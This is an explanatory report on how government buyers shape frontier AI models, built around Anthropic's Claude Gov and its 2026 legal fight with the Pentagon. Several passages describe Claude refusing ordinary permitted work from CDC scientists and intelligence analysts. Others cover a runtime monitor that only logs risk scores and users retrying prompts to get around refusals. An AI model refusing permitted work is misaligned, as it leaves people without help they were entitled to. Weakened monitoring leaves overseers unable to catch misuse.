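# How Government Customers Shape Frontier AI Models

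## How a government customer can change an AI model

Governments buy frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, for work ranging from drafting memos to analysing intelligence. Developers built these models mainly for businesses and the general public. An agency often needs something the public product does not offer, such as a model that reads classified documents or one that doesn't refuse to discuss weapons. When the agency asks for this, the developer may change the model, change the rules for its use, or decline.

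Most of the public record comes from the United States. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The fullest account of how such a model reaches its users comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon in March 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the process among the undisputed facts. Many of these facts rest on Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut, and the process may differ for other developers.

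### One refused request, four places to answer it

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarize an intercepted message about a planned bombing, and the model replies that it cannot help with violent content. This example is invented, but there are reports of similar refusals. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says that the record in a federal appeal describes Claude refusing government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. That commentary is partisan and names the wrong judge as author of the majority opinion, so it is a weak source by itself. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, makes a narrower claim, that the government showed the judges evidence that Claude had refused researchers'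 questions at one agency.

The obstacle may lie in the model's training. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Most habits of refusal come from this later stage, often called alignment. If the examples taught the model to refuse questions about bombings, it may also refuse the analyst's request, because an intercepted plan and a request for a plan use many of the same words. In the strict sense, a refusal is this trained behaviour, which the developer controls. The developer can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on requests like the analyst's, paired with the answers the agency wants. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) mentions a version of Claude that the company fine-tuned for classified networks.

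A runtime safeguard, which is software outside the model that scores, flags or blocks requests and answers while the model is in use, could produce the same blank result. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. If a filter blocked the analyst's request, the model itself might have been able to summarise the message. An operator with access to the servers can loosen a filter or switch it off at any time without changing the model. Who has that access depends on where the software runs. A developer that serves the model from its own cloud controls the filter. On a closed government network, the customer and its contractors have more control. In Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for security agencies, the remaining safeguard only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

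The usage policy is the developer's contractual list of what customers may not do with the model. The developer can amend it in a day because only the text has to change. Anthropic's ordinary policy would bar users from analysing foreign intelligence, but a government addendum permits this where the agency collected the material lawfully. An analyst without that addendum would be in breach even if the model did the analysis well. The court found that Anthropic cannot enforce the policy through the software at the Pentagon and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

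The contract takes precedence over the usage policy. It sets which version of the policy binds the agency, which models the developer delivers and what help the developer owes when something goes wrong. It can also override the policy. An "any lawful use" term, for example, lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the usage policy prohibits it. Neither side can change a contract alone, and agreement can be slow. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged emails and draft language about an "any lawful use" term from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026 without reaching agreement.

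These layers can conflict. An agency's contract may permit work that the model still refuses because nobody has retrained it. A model may also readily do something that the policy forbids, and then only the customer's compliance with the policy prevents it. The analyst's office therefore has to find out which layer stopped the summary before it knows whom to ask.

In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's general commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the District Court, once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to enable use suited to the agency's mission. The court's statement of facts does not specify which layer the repair changed. An email in the record of the winter negotiations describes the issue as "now almost resolved", so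 the repair evidently took more than a quick change of settings.

### Why a deployed model stays as delivered

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model only reads them. If an analyst argues with the model until it produces a summary, the weights do not change, so a colleague who sends a similar message the next morning is using the same model.

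Models pick their words by sampling from a probability distribution, as Anthropic explains in its complaint, so the same prompt might still succeed on a second try. The agency can also place standing instructions ahead of every request, for example that all users are authorised analysts, and this often changes what a model will do. Both workarounds are useful, but the trained tendency remains and can resurface with the next awkward report.

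To change the tendency itself, the developer normally has to deliver a new model. Anthropic's unrebutted evidence was that it cannot update a Claude model like conventional software and must train a new one to replace it completely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then run security tests and evaluations on the replacement before the department approves it for operational use. The analyst therefore gets a fix only after the developer's training schedule allows it and the new model has passed at least two sets of checks. Those checks have to cover more than the repaired refusal, because further training can unintentionally change other behaviour.

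In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The court in California found nothing in the record that explained how Anthropic could do this. In a parallel case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

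The government won that case anyway. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain the department's operations even if the developer had no access afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the court also relied on the possibility of future updates. The two courts differed more about the law than about how the technology works. A developer loses control of a copy once it is delivered but still controls what goes into the next one, and an agency that wants current capabilities has to keep accepting new copies from the same company.

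### Routes from the developer to the agency

How quickly the analyst's complaint reaches someone who can retrain the model depends on how the agency bought it.

Under a direct contract, an analyst's complaint goes to the agency office that manages the contract and then to the developer's staff. A prototype agreement is a more flexible kind of direct US contract, used to develop and test a new system outside the ordinary procurement rules. It shortens the path further because the developer's staff work on the agency's problem during the contract. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was planned to last two years. Anthropic says it agreed to scope and develop uses with the department and eventually design a prototype service for it.

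For government-wide purchasing, the General Services Administration (GSA) agrees terms once, and agencies then order from its list or try models on its shared platform, USAi. In December 2025, Federal News Network reported that 43 agencies had signed up within a few months, with enterprise licences for frontier models at a dollar or less. Agencies get models quickly this way, but each probably has little say over the product, since a buyer that pays a dollar for the same thing as dozens of others is poorly placed to ask for its own version. GSA has the bargaining power instead. On February 27, 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA announced that USAi would suspend every Anthropic model at once.

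A request for changes takes the longest path when the agency gets the model through a platform partner, a cloud company or contractor that supplies the developer's model as part of its own service. The Pentagon has received Claude Gov this way since March 2025. Anthropic provides the model, the partner runs the platform and agrees to the usage policy, and the analyst using the model may work for an agency that has no contract with Anthropic covering that system. The analyst's complaint then has to go through the partner, which has its own priorities. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets federal purchasing policy, acknowledged this difficulty in its December 2025 memorandum on political neutrality in purchased models. In a passage quoted by Federal News Network, it tells agencies that direct changes to a product bought through a third party depend on whether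 the developer is willing to cooperate through that distributor.

Secrecy makes it harder for the developer to see what went wrong, whichever route the customer uses. If the refused message is classified, the developer's engineers may not be allowed to read it, so the developer needs either cleared staff or an unclassified imitation of the text. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A developer that already has clearance can examine the actual failure, which gives it an advantage over a newcomer with an equally good model.

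### Five channels of feedback

Customer feedback here means any report, request, test result or contract demand from a buyer that can lead the developer to change a model or its terms. The developer can learn far more about the model from some of these than from others.

The simplest way for a government customer to change a model is through user reports, in which an analyst writes down what the model refused and why the answer was needed. These reports are unusually important at the Pentagon because Anthropic cannot see the prompts there and doesn't learn of a refusal unless someone reports it. But the reports give an incomplete picture, since people who give up on a tool rarely file one, and a single vivid failure can get more attention than many successes.

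The agency's own tests are more systematic. Before approving a new Claude model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests and only responds to the resulting feedback and requests. How much the tests can show is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that government lawyers, at a hearing on July 30, called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not adequately evaluate them. The District Court observed that the administrative record contains no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to reveal drift or hidden bias. Each side is partly right. A few hundred sample threat reports would quickly expose the analyst's problem, because it occurs in ordinary use, but a test of that size cannot rule out a rare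 failure under conditions the testers did not imagine.

In joint development work, the developer learns what the customer needs before the product is finished. Staff on both sides choose the tasks and decide what a good result looks like. Anthropic says that during its work under the prototype agreement, the Pentagon told it Claude was the best solution for some of the proposals. This is Anthropic's own account, and a flattering one, but it shows a customer steering a developer towards certain uses by telling it where it is ahead of competitors.

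An agency can use contract terms to require a developer to document how it manages risk, supply a model that meets a stated standard, or remove a restriction. These terms need not reflect how the model behaves. In January 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a standard "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts, and the clause's wording did not depend on what Claude could do.

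Finally, a government customer can threaten to stop buying. Anthropic said publicly in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to remove its models from the department's systems unless it dropped its remaining restrictions. Hegseth had told the company at a meeting that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Any large customer can make such a threat, but a government can also designate a company a supply chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency exclude the company's products from its systems and contracts, including work done by other contractors. The California court held one such designation of Anthropic unlawful in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld another, under a different statute, a month later.

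Feedback can also move from one channel to another. The refusals at the public health agency began as a practical complaint, and Anthropic treated them as one. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in court. Steptoe reports that the appeals judges gave the refusal to answer researchers' questions as one reason for finding the Pentagon's decision reasonable. A developer that saw this has a reason to train out refusals before any official encounters them, even though some of those refusals may be justified.

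### Safety judgements and their independence

Every layer in the analyst's case reflects a safety judgement, which is a decision about what a model can do reliably, what it should refuse, which uses are permitted or when it may be released. Developers make most of these judgements, and outside testers and government bodies make some. Here, a safety judgement is called independent if it would be the same even if the customer wanted the opposite.

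A developer's judgement is independent of a customer if the same evidence would have led to the same decision whatever the customer wanted. Suppose an agency asks for a refusal to be removed, and the developer removes it after testing the model on threat reports and finding the summaries accurate. That judgement was independent if the same test results would have led to the same decision for an agency that wanted the refusal kept. Whether the developer did what the customer asked therefore does not show whether its judgement was independent. A company may, for example, turn a customer down to protect its reputation or to please other buyers. Evidence from the customer may properly change the decision. If the agency's tests reveal that the model garbles place names, the developer should take that into account.

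Some safety judgements are factual, such as whether a model can summarise an intercepted message without dropping or inventing details. Tests can settle these, and the agency may be better placed to run them because it has the real messages. More testing does not settle judgements about values, such as whether a model should help with that work at all when the summary will be used in deciding whether to kill someone.

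Anthropic's two remaining restrictions at the Pentagon rest on different kinds of objection, one factual and the other mainly about values. On lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, Anthropic says in its complaint that Claude "has not been trained or tested for that use" and cannot currently do it responsibly. Better models or better tests could overturn that claim. On mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic says it is "unwilling to agree" and argues that AI makes possible a scale of monitoring that Congress did not foresee when it wrote the law. A more accurate model might strengthen this objection. Yet the complaint also says that both restrictions simply reflect what the company knows about Claude's limitations, which makes the surveillance objection sound more technical than the argument behind it.

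The two kinds of judgement can't always be separated, because deciding whether a model is "reliable enough" involves both. For example, tests could establish that the model omits an important detail from two summaries in a hundred, but whether that rate is tolerable depends on how the summaries are used and who is harmed by the omissions. The March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records such a dispute. Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for safe use in the two disputed areas, and the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform.

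The case for independence is stronger for measuring a model's error rate than for deciding how much error to accept in a military task. The measured rate should not change because a general or a sales manager would like it lower. An elected government can claim an authority that a software company lacks to decide how much error is acceptable, but the company can answer that no supplier has to sell a product for a use it thinks wrong.

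## Claude Gov, a model adapted to security agencies' requests

Claude Gov is a group of models that Anthropic adapted for American national security agencies. The Pentagon had been using them for about three months when the company made them public on June 6, 2025. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), credits "direct feedback from our government customers" for the design and lists four improvements. The models refuse less often when given classified information. They are also better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, using languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting complex cybersecurity data.

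The change in refusals needs more explanation than the gains in skill, because Anthropic had trained its ordinary models to be cautious and then reduced that caution for one group of customers. The announcement does not explain why the ordinary models refused classified material, but the likely reason is the risk of leaks. If a member of the public pastes a document stamped "Top Secret" into a chatbot, the document may well have been leaked, so a cautious model has some reason to decline. People on a classified network work with such documents routinely, so a model that declines to read them is of little use there.

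Anthropic did not name the agencies that gave the feedback or the models they had been using. The timing suggests that much of the feedback concerned ordinary commercial models. Government customers could already use two of these, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. In November 2024, Anthropic had also announced a partnership with Palantir, a defence software contractor, to supply Claude to the government through the same cloud.

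Anthropic had commercial reasons to act on the agencies' requests. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* places the launch in a competition for federal business. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Gov, a specialised version of its chatbot, earlier in 2025, with the Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory as its first customers. Anthropic's chief executive later claimed, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), that the company was the first to provide custom models for national security customers. Whether that is right depends partly on whether ChatGPT Gov counts as a custom model or only as a different way of delivering an existing one.

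### Whose account this is

Most of what the public knows about Claude Gov beyond the announcement comes from two sworn declarations that Anthropic filed in its California lawsuit. One is by its chief science officer. The other is by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, who is responsible for selling Claude Gov. His declaration provides nearly all the detail about how the Pentagon receives and tests the models. At the product's launch, he also told the press that Anthropic had built it by "incorporating real-world feedback".

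The government mostly did not contradict him. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a model once it runs on government systems. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model there without the department's consent, though it said an audit was under way. By the time the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August, the government still had not claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

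The government went further on the testing of new models and relied on Ramasamy's description in its own legal argument. It did not contest that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new model. It still argued that such tests might miss something, but it submitted no evidence against Anthropic's claim that they would be good enough to find planted vulnerabilities.

A claim can go undisputed in a lawsuit without having been verified. A party may leave it alone because it is true, because it does not matter to the legal question, or because answering it would mean discussing classified systems in public. Still, the Pentagon runs these systems and had a strong interest in showing that Anthropic could interfere with them, so its silence on that point is fairly good evidence that Anthropic could not. Its silence about how Anthropic handled complaints is weaker evidence, since the case did not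 depend on that.

The claims that Claude Gov is better at languages and cybersecurity analysis have less support. They come from the announcement and Anthropic's complaint, and neither gives figures.

### Wider permissions and a monitor that cannot intervene

Security agencies got a more permissive usage policy along with the more permissive model. Anthropic's ordinary policy prohibits exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons and surveilling people without their consent. The version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. These permissions go well beyond the announcement, which mentions cybersecurity only as a subject for analysis. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

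In its complaint, Anthropic describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. These requests overlap with the uses that the policy newly permitted, although Anthropic has not published a list matching the two.

The government addendum permits analysis of foreign intelligence only if the agency collected it lawfully, and the agency's own lawyers normally decide whether it did. Anthropic cannot inspect the collection, and Claude cannot tell from the text of an intercepted phone call whether a court or an official approved the interception.

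Claude Gov's runtime safeguard is much weaker than the commercial one because it only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. The court's order does not identify who can read them. The scores could help catch an employee who is misusing the system if the agency or its contractor reviews them, but the safeguard has no practical effect if nobody does.

This design is defensible because automatic filters sometimes block harmless requests, and an agency following an attack as it happens may not have time to get a blocked request released. The agency also has its own security staff, who can investigate a suspicious employee with powers that a software company lacks. But the design leaves the refusals trained into the model as the only part of Anthropic's product that can stop a request at the moment a user makes it, and the agencies had asked the company to reduce those refusals.

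### From delivery to replacement

The feedback cycle begins when Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The contractor or cloud company then installs it on a closed network.

Before anyone uses the model for real work, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it for security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They also evaluate its answers to prompts that resemble the work the Pentagon plans to use it for. During these evaluations, testers should notice if the model refuses too much, and may notice if it refuses too little, if they look for that. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

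The testers then send comments and requests to Anthropic, and the company responds. Their complaints tend to be more precise than those users make later, because the testers chose the prompts and may be able to share an unclassified version of them. The Pentagon can approve the model, wait for a better one, or keep the model it already has. The government did not contest that it has this choice. The choice gives the department some protection, because it could decline to install a new version that refused more than the old one.

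When the comments call for a change in the model itself, Anthropic trains a replacement and the cycle starts again. Installing the replacement may be easier than adapting existing work to it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March 2026 that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems, and an official there had predicted in February that untangling it would be very painful. Staff write instructions and build software around a particular model's behavior, and someone has to check all of that work again when the model changes.

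A replacement model also bundles its changes together. Suppose one agency wants better Pashto and another wants fewer refusals about explosives. If Anthropic trains one new model to satisfy both, the first agency cannot get the better Pashto without also getting a model that talks more freely about explosives. Anthropic could avoid this by making a separate model for each agency, but it would have to train and test each one. The announcement refers to "a custom set" of models, so there is more than one, but it does not explain how they differ.

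### What Anthropic cannot learn without the prompts

In an April 2026 filing to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argued that it has no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon deploys it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. This was part of its defence, since a supplier without access to the model cannot sabotage an operation. The lack of access also limits how well Anthropic can improve the product or check what customers do with it.

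Anthropic cannot learn how often the model refuses. Suppose, hypothetically, that the Pentagon passes on 40 complaints about refusals in a month. If users sent 4,000 prompts that month, at least one in a hundred ended badly and the model needs work. If they sent 4 million, the refusals are a rare nuisance, and retraining the model to remove them could do more harm than good. Anthropic would need the total number of prompts to distinguish these cases. An agency could in principle share that number because it reveals much less than the prompts' content, though even a count may show when an operation is in progress.

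Anthropic also cannot tell whether a refusal was a mistake. A user who writes that the model "refused a routine question about a chemical" may have asked about industrial safety or about making a poison, and the company has to trust the description or ask for details that the user may not be allowed to give.

Errors are harder to discover than refusals. An analyst knows immediately when the model has refused, but may never notice that it left one name out of a summary of a long report, and so can't report the error. User feedback therefore pushes the developer towards fixing refusals rather than omissions. The agency can partly correct for this by comparing the model's summaries with those of human analysts in its tests.

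Misuse is the hardest of all to detect because the people responsible don't want to report it. Anthropic relies on the Pentagon to keep its contractual promises, and on the press or a contractor to mention it if the Pentagon doesn't. Anthropic can also ask how Claude is being used, but asking can make the customer distrust it. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, the Pentagon cited this as one reason for distrusting the company.

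Ramasamy also claims in the declaration that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the June 2025 announcement, because agencies whose direct feedback led the company to reduce refusals must have told it that the earlier models refused too much. The claim makes more sense as a statement about general satisfaction, but even then it covers only what customers chose to tell Anthropic, which could not see for itself how Claude performed for them.

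### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The best documented complaint about refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude. The court's order does not include the refused prompts. The agency's scientists study how infections spread and what makes them deadly, and a developer that fears biological weapons will train a public model to be careful with such questions. This may well explain the refusals, but it is an inference from the agency's work.

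According to Ramasamy, Anthropic worked "promptly" to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its "mission and expertise". Outside partners were involved, which suggests that the CDC had received Claude through another company, so at least three organisations had to cooperate on the repair. The email with the phrase "almost resolved" is from a correspondence that began in December 2025, so part of the problem lasted until at least that month.

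The phrase "mission and expertise" implies that Anthropic still considered the refusals right for some users. The commercial model was set for the general public, and the company accepted that a public health agency should get answers that an anonymous user would not. Anthropic had created Claude Gov for the same reason, and now applied that reasoning to scientists who had no connection with intelligence work.

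The government later cited the episode as a reason for the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic. The District Court found no indication that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was dissatisfied with the repair. The D.C. Circuit viewed Claude's refusals in general more harshly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the court treated restrictions trained into the model as "manipulating" the product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court also cited refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

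### When fewer refusals are justified

A developer can mishandle a risky request by helping someone who goes on to do harm or by turning away someone who had a good reason to ask. A simple calculation shows why the balance between these mistakes may differ across groups of users.

Let p be the chance that a request of a certain kind leads to misuse, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit of answering a legitimate user. If the model answers, the expected harm is p·H and the expected benefit is (1−p)·B. The model should refuse when the harm is larger:

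p·H > (1−p)·B

Solving for p gives the refusal threshold, the chance of misuse above which the model should refuse:

p > B / (B + H)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one misuse does 10,000 units of harm and one legitimate answer does 1 unit of good. The model should then answer only if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 10,001. If 1 in 1,000 requests from the general public leads to misuse, the expected harm of answering is 10 and the expected benefit is just under 1, so the model should refuse. If the rate among vetted government staff is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to 0.1 and the benefit is still almost 1, so the model should answer.

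An answer to the same request is equally dangerous in the hands of someone who would misuse it, whether it comes from Claude Gov or the public model, but Claude Gov is less likely to give it to such a person. Claude cannot verify anyone's identity, so the network has to keep unauthorized people out. Anthropic then trains the model for the people who have access.

The benefit may also be greater for an agency. If a correct answer helps an analyst prevent an attack, B could be 20 rather than 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the model should then answer even if 1 request in 1,000 leads to misuse, because the expected benefit of about 20 exceeds the expected harm of 10. This argument is more dangerous than the one from vetting, because almost any agency can say its work is important, and a developer that accepts the claim too easily will end up removing every refusal that a customer dislikes.

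H should include only the extra harm that the model's answer makes possible. An analyst who asks for a summary of a secret report already has the report, so an untrustworthy analyst gains little from the summary. Instructions for making a nerve agent are different because the user may not already have them. This is a good reason to loosen refusals of classified documents first, as Anthropic did.

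Some harms are so great that vetting is not enough. If the harm H is 10 million and the benefit B is 1, the expected harm from vetted staff is 100, which far exceeds the benefit, so the model should still refuse. Help with building a nuclear weapon could be such a case for nearly every user, and Anthropic has separate safeguards for it.

The calculation also depends on access staying narrow. In the June announcement, Anthropic limited Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments. Two months later it made an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), and the court's order describes that agreement as delivering Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The order may be using the name loosely, since in its complaint Anthropic refers only to its "services". If the more permissive models did go to civilian offices across the government, they would have far more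 users, many without security clearances, and a p of 1 in 100,000 would be harder to defend.

### When the agency is the source of the risk

Vetting works against people who would misuse the system without their employer's knowledge. An agency checks applicants' finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and rejects those who seem likely to steal or sell secrets. It does not reject people who will carry out the agency's own instructions, because those are the people it wants to hire.

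Suppose that the misuse the developer fears is a programme to monitor large numbers of Americans, adopted by the agency's leadership and approved by its lawyers. The chance of misuse then includes both the chance that an employee acts alone and the chance that the request serves the programme. To use invented numbers again, if there is a 1 in 20 chance that the agency adopts such a programme, and 1 in 10 requests of the relevant kind would then belong to it, the chance that any one request serves the programme is 1 in 200. With H at 10,000, the expected harm from the programme is 50, while the benefit is about 1. Even if vetting ensured that no employee ever acted alone, the expected harm would still be 50.

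Vetting does not reduce the harm that misuse can cause. A government can do things a rogue employee usually cannot, such as arresting people, denying them visas or putting them on watch lists because of what a model finds. Misuse by an individual also tends to stop when someone notices it, while a government programme has a budget and staff to continue the misuse.

In a democracy, courts, legislatures and inspectors general can also stop an unlawful programme, and they have more legitimacy than a software company. If these controls work well, the 1 in 20 in the example is far too high. But the developer has no special knowledge of how well they work, and neither vetting nor testing will provide that knowledge. It has to make a political estimate that reasonable people will disagree about.

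Anthropic and the Pentagon may disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harm. Anthropic considers mass surveillance of Americans a misuse of Claude, while the Pentagon's position is that any lawful use is proper. If a mass surveillance programme is legal, the Pentagon would count it as a benefit and Anthropic would count it as a harm, whatever numbers are used in the calculation.

Refusals are a poor defence against mass surveillance. Monitoring a population consists of a huge number of small tasks that each look like ordinary office work, such as matching a name with an address or summarising a page of messages. A model trained to refuse these tasks would also be useless for legitimate investigations. This helps to explain why Anthropic put its objection to mass surveillance in the contract. The contract can prohibit a surveillance programme as a whole, but Anthropic would have to find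 out about the programme before it could enforce the prohibition.

### The claim of equal safety testing

In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Its complaint nine months later says more loosely that the models undergo "rigorous safety testing consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI". Neither document names a test or reports a result. The announcement also does not identify the Claude models from which the government versions were made, so readers cannot use these documents to look up the parent model's results and estimate what changed.

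It is also unclear what "same" means for a model that Anthropic altered on purpose. The company could have put Claude Gov through the same tests as its commercial models, but it could not have expected the same results on all of them. Suppose a test contains 1,000 requests about weapons and secret documents, and a commercial model passes by refusing 950. If Claude Gov does what its customers asked for, it will refuse fewer and may fail. Anthropic would then have to set a different pass mark, remove some of the requests or accept the failure. Any of these could be sensible, but each involves a judgement about how much risk to accept from these users. The assurance that the testing was the same does not show which option the company chose.

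The tests must also have had limits. Anthropic says in its complaint that it has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, and that it did not develop the Claude Gov models for autonomous warfare either. This is consistent with the announcement if the commercial models had no such tests, but it means that "the same" testing was designed largely for the public's uses. Work specific to security agencies, such as assessing a threat from fragments of intercepted speech, would need its own tests.

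The Pentagon's evaluations may fill part of this gap, since they use prompts based on the department's work and are outside Anthropic's control. But they have a different weakness as evidence of safety, because the department wants a model that does what its staff ask. Its testers therefore have more reason to record a needless refusal than an answer the model should have withheld. The court's order describes how the evaluations work but gives no results.

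Anthropic could support its claim without disclosing secrets by giving Claude Gov and its commercial parent the same unclassified prompts and publishing how often each refuses. Some prompts would involve ordinary intelligence work, which Claude Gov should refuse less often. Others would be requests that no agency has a good reason to make, such as help with defrauding pensioners, which both models should refuse equally often. If Claude Gov also refused fewer of these, its training would have removed more caution than the agencies asked for.

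## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

Claude Gov's usage policy was permissive, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon worked under those terms for months. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop them, and Anthropic refused. By March 2026 the department had declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Two federal courts have since issued opposite rulings on those declarations.

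Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest chronology in her August 2026 ruling. She based it on the negotiators' emails and sworn statements by both sides, and most of it is undisputed. The Pentagon's version comes mainly from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department and then wrote the memorandum justifying the designation. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) opens with a shorter account, in which the department excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax contractual prohibitions on its use.

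### From a new platform to an ultimatum

The dispute began with talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic that the company would have to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted to replace them with a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report from the conservative site RedState, lists weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses that the company permits. The Pentagon's version of the policy already allowed some of these by January 2026, so it is hard to tell which ones Anthropic conceded in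 the talks.

Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging emails and draft clauses on December 4, 2025. On January 9, while they were still negotiating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. In it, he called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. This probably left Michael with less room to compromise, since an exception for Anthropic would now depart from a general rule.

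Amodei sent a detailed defence of his proposed limits on January 15. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Both sides also made their case in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject in an interview with the New York Times on February 12. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Both negotiators complained in their emails about the "noise".

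On February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure.

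Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with it. Or he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence.

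Lin later cited these threats as evidence that the Pentagon did not regard Anthropic as dangerous, since it had been ready to call the company essential. The threats are less contradictory than she suggests. A department can depend on a product and still worry about its supplier's conditions, and forcing Anthropic to supply its model would have removed them. But the threats undermine the claim that Hegseth feared sabotage, because a company forced to supply its model would have more reason to sabotage it than a willing one.

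Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The directives and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made Army uniforms from using Claude even in its civilian business.

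The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum from Michael dated March 2 and determinations that Hegseth signed on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier he had described the company as a hostile party that posed an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

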